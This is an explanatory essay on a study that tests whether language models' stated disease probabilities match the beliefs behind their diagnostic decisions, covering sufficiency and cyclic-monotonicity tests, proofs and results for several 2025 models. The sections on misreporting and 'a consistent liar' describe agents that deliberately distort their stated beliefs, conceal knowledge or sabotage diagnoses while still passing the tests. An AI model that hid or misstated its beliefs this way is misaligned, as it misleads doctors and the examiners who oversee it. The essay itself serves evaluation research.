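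Asking about the same patient repeatedly can distort both measures, because a patient's five repetitions share the same true state and often the same action. If some repetitions were in the training data and others in the test data, a predictor could use the stated probability and the state to match a test case to the same patient's training cases, then copy the action. When the researchers fit random forests, they prevent this by keeping all of a patient's repetitions in either the training data or the test data. A nearest-neighbour estimate needs a similar precaution, because a case's closest neighbours may be repetitions of the same patient.

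The researchers also repeat the prediction test with the patient's description added to both models. If the agent's utility depends on the description, as with the doctor who worries more about younger patients, adding it should remove some or all of the gain from knowing the true state. They interpret any remaining gain as an inconsistency that the description doesn't explain.

That interpretation is open to doubt. Every agent, including the one in the clinic, sees the description and never the state, so its action can't depend on who is ill among patients with identical descriptions. A predictor that made full use of the description would therefore gain nothing from the true state. Any gain may only mean that the predictor had too few cases to learn how the description affects the agent's choices. The comparison without the description is the one that tests whether the stated probability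 is sufficient.

### A sharp belief and a noisy report

Suppose another agent at the same clinic has the right beliefs, 0.1 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, and diagnoses only the second group. But it states its belief for only four patients out of five, chosen at random, and for the fifth it states the other group's probability.

This agent has coherent and accurate beliefs and acts on them, but it fails the test. A fifth of the patients to whom it assigns a probability of 0.5 belong to the first group. It rules out the disease in these patients, and only 10% of them have it. A forecaster can therefore use the agent's actions to correct the errors in its reports. With the reports alone, the forecaster's average squared error is 0.196, and learning the actions lowers it by 13%, to 0.17.

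So failing the test refutes the claim that the agent's report is its belief, but not the claim that the agent has a belief. It also doesn't show why the report and the belief differ, since an agent that deliberately misreported a random fifth of its beliefs would produce the same data.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) illustrate the same statistical problem in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, using simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removes the correlation. But controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, in which only 40% of the variation reflects the real temperature, leaves a correlation of 0.33. This spurious link was statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. In the sufficiency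 test, the belief corresponds to the temperature and the stated probability to the ratings.

Westfall and Yarkoni show that the rate of false findings rises with the sample size, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the link that remains after controlling for a noisy measure. With enough patients, an agent whose reports were only slightly noisy would fail a test of whether the conditional mutual information is exactly zero. The size of the violation is therefore more informative than its statistical significance.

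Asking repeatedly can help separate noise from a consistent omission. If the examiner asks the unreliable agent about each patient five times and uses its most common answer, that answer is wrong for only about 6% of patients. Knowing the action then reduces the squared error by 5% instead of 13%, and more repetitions would bring the reduction close to zero. The agent that says 0.3 for everyone would still fail, with a reduction of 19%, however often the examiner asked. This works only if the examiner combines the answers before running the test. Yamin and colleagues count their five repetitions as separate cases, giving 1,000 cases from 200 patients, so the noise in each answer remains.

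Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations can add noise. A model that reasons before answering may reach one view of a patient when it states a probability and another when it decides. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Smolin and Wilder, finds that a model's stated probabilities for the same case agree more closely when they follow the same initial reasoning. Asking both questions after the same reasoning would reduce this noise, but if that reasoning already mentioned a probability, the model could copy it into one answer and base its decision on it.

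Smolin and Wilder instead treat the belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects imperfectly. They estimate it from a model's answers to 16 different questions about the same case, then repeat the sufficiency test with this estimate in place of a single stated probability. They measure how strongly the decision and the true state vary together when the estimated belief is held fixed, as a percentage of how common the state is. The clinic agent that says 0.3 for everyone would score 33%. Highly capable models averaged below 5%.

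This suggests that a model can fail with a single report and still act much as if it had a belief. It doesn't show how much of the failure in the medical study came from noise, because Smolin and Wilder used different tasks and mostly different models. Their estimate of the belief also uses all 16 answers, including the decision they are testing, so it already contains some of the information in that decision. This makes the condition easier to satisfy than if they left the decision out.

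## Do choices move with the stated probability?

Yamin and colleagues show that passing the sufficiency test is not enough, using the example of an agent that ignores the patient's record. The agent states a random probability of disease and separately picks one of its three actions at random. It passes because its action carries no information about who is ill. If the stated probability is the belief behind an agent's choices, those choices should also shift in a consistent direction as the probability rises. The *monotonicity test* checks whether they do. It uses only the stated probabilities and the actions, so the examiner doesn't need to know which patients are ill.

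### Two actions

If an agent can only diagnose the disease or rule it out, the expected advantage of diagnosing is a straight line in p, the probability that the patient is ill, whatever the utilities are. For the first agent in the opening example, diagnosing is better by 20 if the patient is ill and worse by 4 if not. Its expected advantage is therefore 20p − 4(1 − p) = 24p − 4, which rises with p and crosses zero at p = 1/6.

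A perturbed utility maximiser, which chooses with some randomness, never becomes less likely to take one of two actions when that action's advantage over the other grows. This agent's chance of diagnosing therefore can't fall as p rises. For a saboteur who wants diagnoses to be wrong, the line slopes down, so the chance of diagnosing can't rise. The examiner doesn't know the utility function, so they can't tell in advance which way the line slopes, but no utility function allows the chance of diagnosing to rise and then fall.

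The first version of the medical study, from February 2026, proved that this also holds for some agents that distort probabilities, as in prospect theory. The result requires that a higher p always give disease at least as much weight and that the weights on the two states add up to 1.

### Three or more actions

Once the agent can also defer, the rule no longer applies to each action separately. If the first agent chooses by the softmax rule with τ = 1, its choice probabilities are:

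| Belief | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 46% | 37% |
| 0.8 | Under 1% | 10% | 90% |

Deferring has a utility of −3 at every value of p, yet the agent defers most often when p is intermediate. As p rises, the agent first switches from ruling out to deferring, then from deferring to diagnosing. A test that required the frequency of each action to only rise or only fall with p would wrongly reject this agent.

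The right condition for several actions is *cyclic monotonicity*. Let q(b) be the list of the agent's choice probabilities at belief b, and v(b) the list of the actions' expected utilities. The product q(b)·v(b) multiplies each choice probability by the matching expected utility and adds up the results. Take any beliefs b₁, …, b_M in any order, and return to the start by setting b_{M+1} = b₁. The condition is

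Σₘ q(bₘ)·(v(bₘ) − v(bₘ₊₁)) ≥ 0

If the agent used, at each belief, the choice probabilities it actually uses at the previous belief in the cycle, its total expected utility could not go up.

The proof takes only a few lines. At belief bₘ₊₁, the agent could have used the choice probabilities q(bₘ) but used q(bₘ₊₁), so

q(bₘ₊₁)·v(bₘ₊₁) − C(q(bₘ₊₁)) ≥ q(bₘ)·v(bₘ₊₁) − C(q(bₘ))

Add up these inequalities around the cycle. Every cost appears once on each side, so the costs cancel, leaving

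Σₘ q(bₘ₊₁)·v(bₘ₊₁) ≥ Σₘ q(bₘ)·v(bₘ₊₁)

Because the cycle returns to its start, the left side equals Σₘ q(bₘ)·v(bₘ), and moving every term to the left gives the condition. The costs cancel only if the same function C applies at every belief.

Economists had already used cyclic monotonicity to test people. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016) describe it as the many-variable version of the fact that a convex curve's slope never decreases. Their subjects played variants of matching pennies, a game in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. The quantal response hypothesis is that players make random mistakes but choose an action more often when its expected payoff is higher.

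Melo and colleagues rejected the hypothesis when they pooled all the subjects, but failed to reject it for more than half of them individually. They took this as a sign that people differ substantially, though it is also harder to reject any hypothesis with one person's data. Because they had set the payoffs, they could calculate the expected utilities directly, assuming subjects were risk-neutral. With a language model, the examiner has to treat the utilities as unknown.

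### One index for two states

Cyclic monotonicity becomes much simpler when the state has only two values. Let

dₐ = u(a, disease) − u(a, no disease)

The number dₐ is how much better action a is if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The expected utility of the action is u(a, no disease) + p × dₐ. When the belief changes from p to p′, each action's expected utility changes by (p′ − p) × dₐ.

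Now take a cycle of just two beliefs, with p less than p′. The condition becomes

(p′ − p) × [Σₐ qₐ(p′) dₐ − Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ] ≥ 0

Since p′ − p is positive, the bracket can't be negative. Define the index

m(p) = Σₐ qₐ(p) dₐ

which is the average of the weights dₐ, each counted according to how often the agent takes that action. The index must never fall as p rises.

Longer cycles impose no further restriction. For a cycle of any length, the condition requires Σₘ m(pₘ)pₘ to be at least as large as Σₘ m(pₘ)pₘ₊₁. If the index m(p) never falls as p rises, the first sum pairs the largest values of m with the largest values of p, and no other pairing gives a higher total.

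For the first agent in the opening example, the weights are −20 for ruling out, 0 for deferring and 4 for diagnosing. Multiplying every weight by a positive number doesn't affect whether the index rises. Adding a constant to every weight doesn't either, because the choice probabilities add up to 1. We can therefore rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1, which gives 0, 0.83 and 1. The second agent, which considers both errors equally bad, has weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. A weight doesn't measure how attractive an action is overall. If deferring became worse by the same amount in both states, both agents would defer less, but their weights would stay the same.

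A perturbed utility maximiser has a single best set of choice probabilities at each belief. If it chooses different sets at two beliefs, each set is strictly better than the other at the belief where it was chosen, so the index must strictly rise between the two beliefs.

### Searching for the weights

The examiner doesn't know the weights, so the test looks for any that work. Yamin and colleagues sort the cases by stated probability and divide them into five bins of roughly equal size. They calculate the share of each action in each bin, then solve a linear program:

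maximise γ, subject to m(bin k + 1) − m(bin k) ≥ γ for every pair of neighbouring bins whose shares differ

One action must have a weight of 0, another a weight of 1, and the rest must lie between. Without these limits, the program could enlarge the steps indefinitely by scaling up the weights. The researchers don't know which actions should have weights of 0 and 1, so they try every ordered pair (six programs for three actions) and keep the highest γ. This is the largest minimum step between such neighbouring bins that any choice of weights can achieve. If it is negative, the index falls between at least one such pair of bins under any choice of weights.

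An example with three bins is easier to follow:

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose | Index with weights 0, 0.5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| High | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The index rises by 0.4 each time, although deferral rises and then falls. If the weight on deferral is w, the two steps are 0.2 + 0.4w and 0.6 − 0.4w, and the smaller step is largest at w = 0.5. But both steps are positive for every w from 0 to 1, so the first agent's weights would also pass. The program finds the weights that make the smallest step as large as possible, and these needn't be the agent's own.

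With two actions, there is much less freedom in choosing the weights. Suppose an agent diagnoses 20% of patients in the low bin, 70% in the middle bin and 30% in the high bin. If diagnosing has a weight of 1 and ruling out has a weight of 0, the steps are 0.5 and −0.4. Swapping the weights gives −0.5 and 0.4. The worst step is −0.4 with the first weights and −0.5 with the second. The better of these is −0.4, so the agent fails. It could still pass the sufficiency test, since its decisions may depend only on the stated probability.

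The statistic γ lies between −1 and 1, but a good score is usually far below 1. The index runs only from 0 to 1, and five bins have four steps between them, so γ can't exceed 0.25 if all four steps count. It can be higher only when some neighbouring bins have identical shares, because those steps aren't counted.

That exception means a single accidental choice can sharply change the statistic for a decisive agent. Suppose an agent never diagnoses below some threshold and always diagnoses above it, and its diagnosis shares in the five bins are 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. Only the two steps of 0.5 count, so γ is 0.5. If the agent accidentally diagnoses one of 200 patients in the lowest bin, the first step becomes −0.005 and counts, and γ drops to −0.005. A tiny negative value is therefore weak evidence of incoherence.

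Bins can also hide erratic behaviour. An agent that diagnosed whenever its stated percentage was odd and ruled out whenever it was even would reverse its decision at every percentage point. But each bin would contain both odd and even percentages, so the share of diagnoses in every bin might be close to a half.

The algorithm uses only the order of the stated probabilities. If an agent reported the square of its belief, each bin would contain the same cases and γ would be the same. γ would also be the same if the agent reported one minus its belief, because reversing both the bins and the weights leaves every step unchanged. A high score therefore shows that choices follow the order of the stated numbers, but not that the numbers are on the right scale.

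### An assumption in the first version

The first version of the study tested actions in pairs, using only the cases in which the agent took one of the two. Within each pair, the first action's share of those cases had to move in a single direction as the stated probability rose. To justify this, Yamin and colleagues assumed *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that the odds of choosing one action over another don't depend on what else is available.

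Softmax agents satisfy this assumption, but many reasonable agents don't. Suppose a doctor who can only diagnose a disease or rule it out would diagnose it in 50 of 100 similar patients and rule it out in the other 50. If she can also defer, she defers for 40 of the patients in whom she would have ruled it out, and still diagnoses the same 50. Just adding this third option raises the odds of diagnosing over ruling out from 1:1 to 5:1.

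Cyclic monotonicity doesn't need the assumption, so a violation of the assumption can't explain a failure in the current version. However, the current version is also more lenient. If we swap the low and middle rows of the three-bin example, the agent mostly defers when its stated probability is low, mostly rules out the disease in the middle, and mostly diagnoses when it is high. Between deferring and diagnosing, it chooses diagnosis 25% of the time in the low bin, never in the middle and 80% of the time in the high bin, so the first version would have rejected it. The current version passes it with a γ of 0.23, using weights of 0 for deferring, 0.71 for ruling out and 1 for diagnosing. These weights imply that illness makes deferring worse by more than it makes a missed diagnosis worse. The test allows such preferences, though they would be strange for a doctor.

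### Passing by luck

Economists worry that revealed preference tests can be too easy to pass, and a flexible test raises the same worry. *How demanding is the revealed preference approach to demand* (Beatty and Crawford, 2010) notes that when data pass, the result may be a success for the theory or a sign that almost any data would have passed.

The chance of passing the monotonicity test by luck can be calculated exactly. The shares of the three actions in each bin add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and each bin can be plotted as a point in a plane. Choosing weights amounts to choosing a direction in that plane and ranking the points by how far along it they lie. The agent passes if some direction ranks the five points in the order of their bins.

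Five points can be ordered in 120 ways, but turning the direction through a full circle produces only 20 of them. The ranking changes only when two points tie, which happens twice for each of the ten pairs. If the differences between bins are pure noise, every order is equally likely, so the chance of passing is 20 in 120, or one in six. With two actions, the points lie on a line, which can be read in only two directions, so the chance is 2 in 120, or one in 60.

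Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out the count for any number of points and dimensions. He compared the problem to an art judge who scores paintings on several attributes and ranks them by a weighted average. If Q(n, d) is the number of possible rankings of n paintings with d attributes, then

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n × Q(n, d − 1)

Four paintings with two attributes have 12 possible rankings and four with one attribute have 2, so five with two attributes have 12 + 4 × 2 = 20. The formula assumes that the points don't line up in special ways, such as three on one line. Applied to the monotonicity test, it gives these chances of passing on noise alone:

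| Number of actions | Five bins | Six bins |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 60% | 24% |
| 5 | 100% | 67% |

Cover's result shows that every order is possible once the number of dimensions is at least one less than the number of points. A test with five actions and five bins is therefore almost impossible to fail. The same is true of three actions and three bins, which is why the swapped rows still passed. More bins make the test stricter, but each bin then contains fewer cases, so sampling error is more likely to make a coherent agent fail.

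The agent that reports and acts at random has a one-in-six chance of a positive γ. Otherwise γ will usually be slightly negative, but only through sampling error, because the agent's true choice probabilities are the same in every bin. Yamin and colleagues' definition of a perturbed utility maximiser doesn't quite exclude this agent, although they say it isn't one. A strictly convex cost function can have a corner at equal choice probabilities that is steep enough to keep the agent there whatever it believes.

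The size of γ is therefore more informative than its sign. With 200 cases per bin, a share has a standard error of at most about 0.035, or 0.08 if each patient's five repetitions fall in the same bin and always agree. Noise could easily produce a γ of 0.01, but a γ of 0.1 with all four steps counting means the index rises by at least 0.4 from the first bin to the last, which is very unlikely if the agent's choices don't depend on its stated probability.

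## What passing both tests proves

Suppose an examiner had so much data that luck played no part in the results. Yamin and colleagues prove what passing both tests would then mean. Their theorem concerns the joint distribution of an agent's stated probabilities, its actions and the true states. Some perturbed utility maximiser whose belief is the stated probability would produce exactly that distribution if and only if two conditions hold:

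- Once an observer knows the stated probability, the action gives no further help in predicting the state (sufficiency).
- The choice probabilities are cyclically monotone for some utility function that depends only on the action and the state (monotonicity).

For at least one pair of actions, the utility function must make the advantage of one over the other depend on the belief. Otherwise, a utility function that is zero everywhere would satisfy the second condition no matter what the agent did. The result is a representation theorem, like de Finetti's for stated probabilities and Afriat's for purchases.

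### Building an agent that fits the data

The derivations of the two tests already give one direction of the proof by showing that a perturbed utility maximiser that reports its belief meets both conditions.

To prove the other direction, we construct an agent that matches any given data meeting both conditions. The agent's belief is the stated probability, accurate or not, and its utility function is the one from the monotonicity condition. We then need to find a cost that makes the observed choice probabilities optimal.

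This step uses a theorem that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar published in 1966. If a list of slopes never decreases from left to right, some convex curve has those slopes. Rockafellar proved the equivalent for many variables, with cyclic monotonicity as the condition on the slopes. Here the slopes are the choice probabilities q, and the points are the lists of expected utilities v. De Pascale, Kausamo and Wyczesany (2023), in *60 years of cyclic monotonicity*, give a proof that constructs the convex function. Pick any observed pair (v₀, q₀) and let W(v) be the largest value of

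q₀·(v₁ − v₀) + q₁·(v₂ − v₁) + … + qₙ·(v − vₙ)

over all chains of observed pairs. Cyclic monotonicity means that going round a loop never increases this sum, so W can't grow without limit. Now define the cost of any choice probabilities λ as

C(λ) = the largest value of λ·v − W(v) over all v

By this definition, λ·v(b) − C(λ) is at most W(v(b)). The two are equal when λ = q(b), because q(b) is the slope of W at v(b). The observed choice probabilities are therefore optimal at every belief.

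As an example of such a loss, suppose an agent has two actions, and a correct decision has utility 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantage of diagnosing is then 2p − 1, where p is the probability that diagnosing is correct.

| Stated probability | Advantage of diagnosing | Share of patients diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 90% |

Suppose the cost depends on the share diagnosed, with a slope of −0.9 up to 10%, −0.3 from 10% to 40%, 0.3 from 40% to 90%, and 0.9 above 90%. The agent does best to raise this share until the slope exceeds the advantage of diagnosing. At a stated probability of 0.8, it stops at 90%, where the slope rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The same rule gives the other two rows.

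Whether the patient is ill or well, the constructed agent chooses its action with probabilities q(p). The real agent does the same, by the sufficiency condition. The two agents therefore produce the same distribution of stated probabilities, states and actions, which completes the proof.

### Costs that are not strictly convex

The original definition of a perturbed utility maximiser required a strictly convex cost, but Rockafellar's theorem guarantees only a convex one, which can have straight stretches. Yamin and colleagues relax the definition in their theorem to allow such costs. An agent with such a cost may have several equally good sets of choice probabilities, so the first direction of the proof requires the agent to break ties the same way for all patients about whom it has the same belief.

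Some strange agents meet the relaxed definition. For example, the earlier agent that ruled out a disease at 0.2, diagnosed it at 0.5 and ruled it out again at 0.8 qualifies under the theorem if it could have deferred but never did. Suppose diagnosing and ruling out always have a utility of 0, while deferring has a utility of −1 if the patient is ill and −2 if not. The agent is then always indifferent between the two actions it uses, so it can switch between them freely. This utility function still qualifies because the disadvantage of deferring depends on the belief. In the linear program, weights of 0, 0 and 1 give an index of zero in every bin, so γ can't be negative for an agent that never uses one of its actions.

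A positive γ rules this out. With a finite number of bins, a positive γ leaves enough slack to curve the straight segments of the cost function without changing any choice. In the example above, adding 0.1 times the square of the share diagnosed makes the cost strictly convex, and the three shares remain optimal.

Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, prove a related result for an observer who knows the value of every option. If choice probabilities vary continuously and the observer sees them for every possible list of values, cyclic monotonicity guarantees that there is a cost under which the observed probabilities are the single best choice for each list. The result also shows that we can infer little from such a representation about what happens inside an agent. A person whose valuation of each option depends on the alternatives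 can have cyclic preferences, yet choose each option with exactly the same probability as someone with stable values and a convex cost.

### What further tests could add

If an agent meets both conditions, no further test of the same data can reject it without assuming something about its utility function. Any statistic that an examiner calculates from the stated probabilities, actions and states would be the same for the constructed agent, which really holds the stated beliefs.

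The patients' records are not part of those data. The agent described earlier states 0.3 for everyone and diagnoses people by the first letter of their surname. If half the patients have surnames in the first half of the alphabet, the theorem matches this agent with one that diagnoses each patient on a coin toss. An examiner who looked at the records could easily tell the two agents apart, since a perturbed utility maximiser must have the same choice probabilities for any two patients about whom it holds the same belief. Checking this would be a stricter test, but it would need many repetitions per patient, because five are too few to tell a coin toss from a firm rule with much confidence.

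### Reports that keep the order but change the numbers

With two states, the monotonicity test uses only the order of the stated probabilities, so an agent that believes b but always reports r = b² still passes it. The agent also passes the sufficiency test, because b can be worked out from r. The agent also passes both tests under any other rule that always gives a higher belief a higher report.

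An examiner who took these reports as beliefs would misjudge what the agent wants. The first agent in the opening example rules out the disease below a belief of 0.15, defers up to 0.25 and diagnoses above that. If it reports the square of its belief, its decisions fit another utility function:

| Probability used | Starts deferring at | Starts diagnosing at | Missed disease | False alarm | Deferral |
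|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its belief | 0.15 | 0.25 | −20 | −4 | −3 |
| Its report | 0.0225 | 0.0625 | −166.7 | −4 | −3.75 |

The examiner would conclude that the agent considers a missed disease about 42 times as bad as a false alarm, when the true figure is five.

An agent that reports r = 1 − b also passes. Swap its utilities for the two states, so that ũ(a, disease) = u(a, no disease) and ũ(a, no disease) = u(a, disease). Then

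r × ũ(a, disease) + (1 − r) × ũ(a, no disease) = (1 − b) × u(a, no disease) + b × u(a, disease)

The right-hand side is the agent's true expected utility, so every choice stays optimal with the same cost. If the agent really wants correct diagnoses, the swapped utility function rewards wrong ones, so the examiner can't tell this agent from one that reports its beliefs honestly but wants wrong diagnoses.

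The tests do catch some distortions. An agent that rounds its reported beliefs to the nearest 10% can fail the sufficiency test, because its actions may distinguish patients for whom it reports the same probability. An agent that scrambles the order of its reports, for example by swapping the reports it would give for beliefs of 0.2 and 0.5, can fail the monotonicity test.

### Restoring the direction and the scale

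Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that the theory's predictions depend critically on what the analyst knows about the decision problem. In the diagnostic task, the examiner can fix the direction of the reports with one small assumption, that a patient's being ill favours diagnosing over ruling out. The weight on diagnosing must then exceed the weight on ruling out, so the first agent would fail if it reported 1 − b. An honest saboteur would also fail, because the assumption is false for it. The assumption does not help detect squared reports.

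Knowing the payoffs can restore the scale, which is one reason to run experiments with stated payoffs. If we knew that the first agent's utilities were those in the top row of the table, it should start deferring at 0.15. If it started deferring when it reported 0.0225, we would know that the report was not its belief.

But the agent has to value the payoffs as the examiner intends. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, analyses scoring rules that pay in chances of winning a prize. If the prize is worth more to the agent in one state, its best report satisfies

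reported odds of illness = believed odds × (value of prize if ill / value of prize if well)

An agent with a belief of 0.4 and a prize worth twice as much in illness would report about 0.57.

Tsakas shows that one extra choice reveals the direction of this error. Suppose a Democrat has reported her probability that her party's candidate will win an election. The experimenter then asks her to choose between two coin tosses. With the first, either she gets a $10,000 prize and the campaign gets a $10,000 donation, or neither happens. With the second, exactly one of these happens. The donation makes a win more likely, so if she values the prize more when her candidate wins, she will want the prize and the donation to come together. Choosing the first toss therefore shows that her report was too high, and choosing the second shows it was too low. Like scoring rules, this method is hard to apply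 to a language model because it relies on a promised reward.

The examiner can also recover the scale from the true diagnoses by assuming that the agent's beliefs are accurate. Suppose 30% of the patients to whom the agent gives a probability of 0.09 are ill, as are 50% of those at 0.25 and 80% of those at 0.64. Under that assumption, the agent must be reporting the squares of its beliefs. But it might instead sincerely underestimate the risk, and the data can't distinguish the two explanations. Recovering the direction requires only the weaker assumption that patients the agent considers more likely to be ill are in fact ill more often.

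### Three or more states

All four tasks in the medical study have two states. With three or more, the examiner can detect some distortions that would pass with two. Suppose an infection is bacterial, viral or fungal, and an agent prescribes antibiotics whenever it thinks a bacterial cause is more likely than not. The agent squares its three probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1 before reporting them.

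| Reported probabilities (bacterial, viral, fungal) | Believed probability of bacterial | Prescribes antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51, 0.49, 0 | 0.505 | Yes |
| 0.51, 0, 0.49 | 0.505 | Yes |
| 0.51, 0.245, 0.245 | 0.419 | No |

The third report is midway between the first two. If the reports were the agent's beliefs, the advantage of prescribing would be a linear function of them. Prescribing at the first two would then imply that prescribing is at least as good as not prescribing at the third. Unless the agent is indifferent at all three, its reports are not its beliefs.

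In general, the regions of beliefs where each action is best must form a *power diagram*, which means that a different linear function is largest in each region. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) proves that a finite set of answers can come from maximising an expected score if and only if the regions have this form. With three states, some divisions into convex polygons are not power diagrams. With two states, the beliefs lie on a line, and *Bins* (Whitmeyer, 2026) points out that every division of a line into intervals is a power diagram. Some utility function could therefore explain the thresholds of the agent that squared its beliefs.

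An agent can pass both tests even if its reports distort its beliefs linearly. For example, an agent that moves every probability it reports a fifth of the way towards one third will look less certain than it is. But its expected utilities are linear in its reports as well as in its beliefs, so some other utility function explains its choices equally well, with the same cost. Swapping the labels "viral" and "fungal" in every report doesn't affect the test either.

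A test with three states would also need more data, because the examiner would have to group cases by two probabilities instead of one. Using five ranges for each probability would give up to 25 groups.

### A consistent liar

The agent that reports the square of its belief could be lying deliberately. It might tell a doctor that a patient's risk is 4% when it believes the risk is 20%, and the tests would not catch the lie. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deceive the examiner, and they describe a pass as closer to failing to disprove the report than to proving that the agent believes it.

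An agent can also hide information altogether. Suppose the agent in the clinic with two groups of patients knows each group's true risk but states 0.3 for everyone and defers every time. It would produce the same data as an honest agent that can't tell the groups apart. The sufficiency test detects hidden knowledge only if the agent uses that knowledge in the decisions being tested. To hide it, the agent has to give up decisions it would have preferred, but it could still use the information elsewhere.

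Asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations doesn't prevent this, because an agent that follows the same rule in both doesn't need to remember what it said before.

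## Results of the two tests on language models

Since an agent that consistently distorts its reports can pass both tests, a failure is more informative than a pass. Yamin and colleagues looked for failures in three language models from 2025. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before answering. The other models were DeepSeek-R1, which also reasons first, and Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout, which doesn't. They tested each of these four set-ups on all four medical tasks, with 1,000 cases per combination.

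In the crying task, the question is whether the infant has colic. The researchers had not yet been able to release the pediatrician's probability models for the two tasks about children, so outsiders could not repeat that half of the experiment.

The probability prompt describes the patient and requires an answer of exactly two lines, with numbers for "No" and "Yes". Its sample answer gives 0.50 to both. The decision prompt also limits the answer to two lines, and its question is whether the patient is "likely" to have the condition. Neither prompt mentions treatment or the consequences of a mistake.

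This wording makes the decision more like a second report of the model's probability than a doctor's choice. A model could simply answer whether the probability is above one half, without weighing a missed disease against a false alarm. Its answers would still fit the theory, with the two errors treated as equally bad, but they would be weak evidence of whether it acts on its stated probabilities when something is at stake.

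A deferral could also depend on how much the description contains. Suppose a model states 0.5 both for patients described only by age and sex and for patients with conflicting symptoms, but defers only on the first group. If the disease is more common in one group than in the other, deferral is correlated with the disease among patients with the same stated probability, and the model fails the sufficiency test.

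### How much the action reveals

To measure how far the models fail the sufficiency test, the researchers trained one random forest to predict the disease from the stated probability and another to predict it from both the stated probability and the action. The table shows the percentage by which adding the action reduced the squared error on patients held back from training. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero.

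| Task | GPT-5 minimal | GPT-5 high | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4* | 9.9* | 22.4* | 14.6* | 16.3 |
| Crying | 6.3 | 6.9* | −3.5 | 11.1* | 5.2 |
| Fever | −0.1 | 1.9* | 1.5 | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 30.1* | 7.7 |
| Average | 6.2 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 15.2 | |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models' stated probabilities imperfectly summarize what their decisions reveal, but that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is true on average, but DeepSeek-R1's actions reduced the squared error by 22% on heart disease and by almost nothing on the other tasks. The clinic agent that said 0.3 for everyone had a reduction of 19%, so DeepSeek-R1's stated probabilities on heart disease left out more than that agent's did. Outside heart disease, the average reduction for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 was only 1.5%.

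It's not clear that the models report their beliefs less faithfully on heart disease. That is the only task for which the researchers describe spreading the cases evenly from low to high risk, so the other tasks may give a model fewer opportunities to fail. Some of the heart descriptions also include an ultrasound finding that nearly settles the diagnosis, such as a heart that pumps out an unusually small share of its blood with each beat. A model might be much more willing to decide about such a patient without stating a much higher probability.

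Rounding can't explain the heart results. Suppose a model has accurate beliefs but rounds them to the nearest 10 percentage points before reporting them. Its actions could then distinguish a patient at 26% from one at 34%, but this would reduce the squared error by less than 1%.

Random variation in the reports could explain somewhat more. When the researchers asked about the same heart patient repeatedly, the answers had a standard deviation of about 0.06 for GPT-5 at high reasoning and 0.08 for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and DeepSeek-R1. If the models' beliefs were accurate, this noise could account for a reduction of at most about 4%. For DeepSeek-R1, even the lower end of the confidence interval is close to 10%. But the same noise could account for a larger reduction if a model compressed its reports into a narrow range.

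There is little evidence that more reasoning makes GPT-5's reports more complete. On the heart disease task, the reduction was smaller at high reasoning than at minimal reasoning, but the confidence intervals overlap widely. On the other three tasks, the reduction was slightly larger at high reasoning.

### Did every model fail on every task?

The researchers' other measure, conditional mutual information, gives a much worse result for the models. The estimates range from 0.02 to 0.42 nats, with a 95% confidence interval above zero in all 16 combinations. Taken at face value, these results mean that no model's stated probability was sufficient on any task, but there are good reasons to think many of the estimates are too high.

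For DeepSeek-R1 on crying infants, the estimate is 0.17 nats (the usual unit for this method). If that were correct, learning the action would reduce the best forecaster's squared error by at least a quarter. Instead, the random forest's forecasts were 3.5% worse when it was given the action. An input that carries no information often makes forecasts slightly worse, because the forest fits accidental patterns in it. A forest can also miss a weak pattern, but it would be surprising if it missed one that strong.

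To test whether poor calibration explained the failures, the researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities using isotonic regression. This method replaces each probability with the rate of disease among patients with similar stated probabilities, and merges neighbouring values wherever the rate would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises. Every estimate stayed above zero, so they concluded that poor calibration didn't explain the failures. Oddly, 15 of the 16 estimates rose.

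For GPT-5 at high reasoning on heart disease, the estimate rose from 0.08 to 0.33 nats, which is more than any decision could reveal. If risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster has 0.69 nats of uncertainty about whether a patient is ill. Learning each patient's exact risk would reduce this to 0.50 nats on average. The full description therefore provides only about 0.19 nats of information, and a decision based on it can't provide more.

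Estimates of this kind tend to be too high when the data fall into many small groups. Suppose a model passes the sufficiency test perfectly and states 20 different round numbers, each for ten patients. Within a group of ten, the patients it diagnoses will still, by chance, be ill somewhat more or less often than the others. Because of these chance differences, an estimator that simply counted cases would give about 0.1 nats on average, although the true value is zero.

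Asking about each patient five times wouldn't help if the model always gave the same answers. The 1,000 cases would contain the same chance patterns as the original 200, so the estimate would still be about 0.1. If the examiner treated the 1,000 cases as independent, the confidence interval would run from about 0.07 to 0.13 and wrongly exclude zero.

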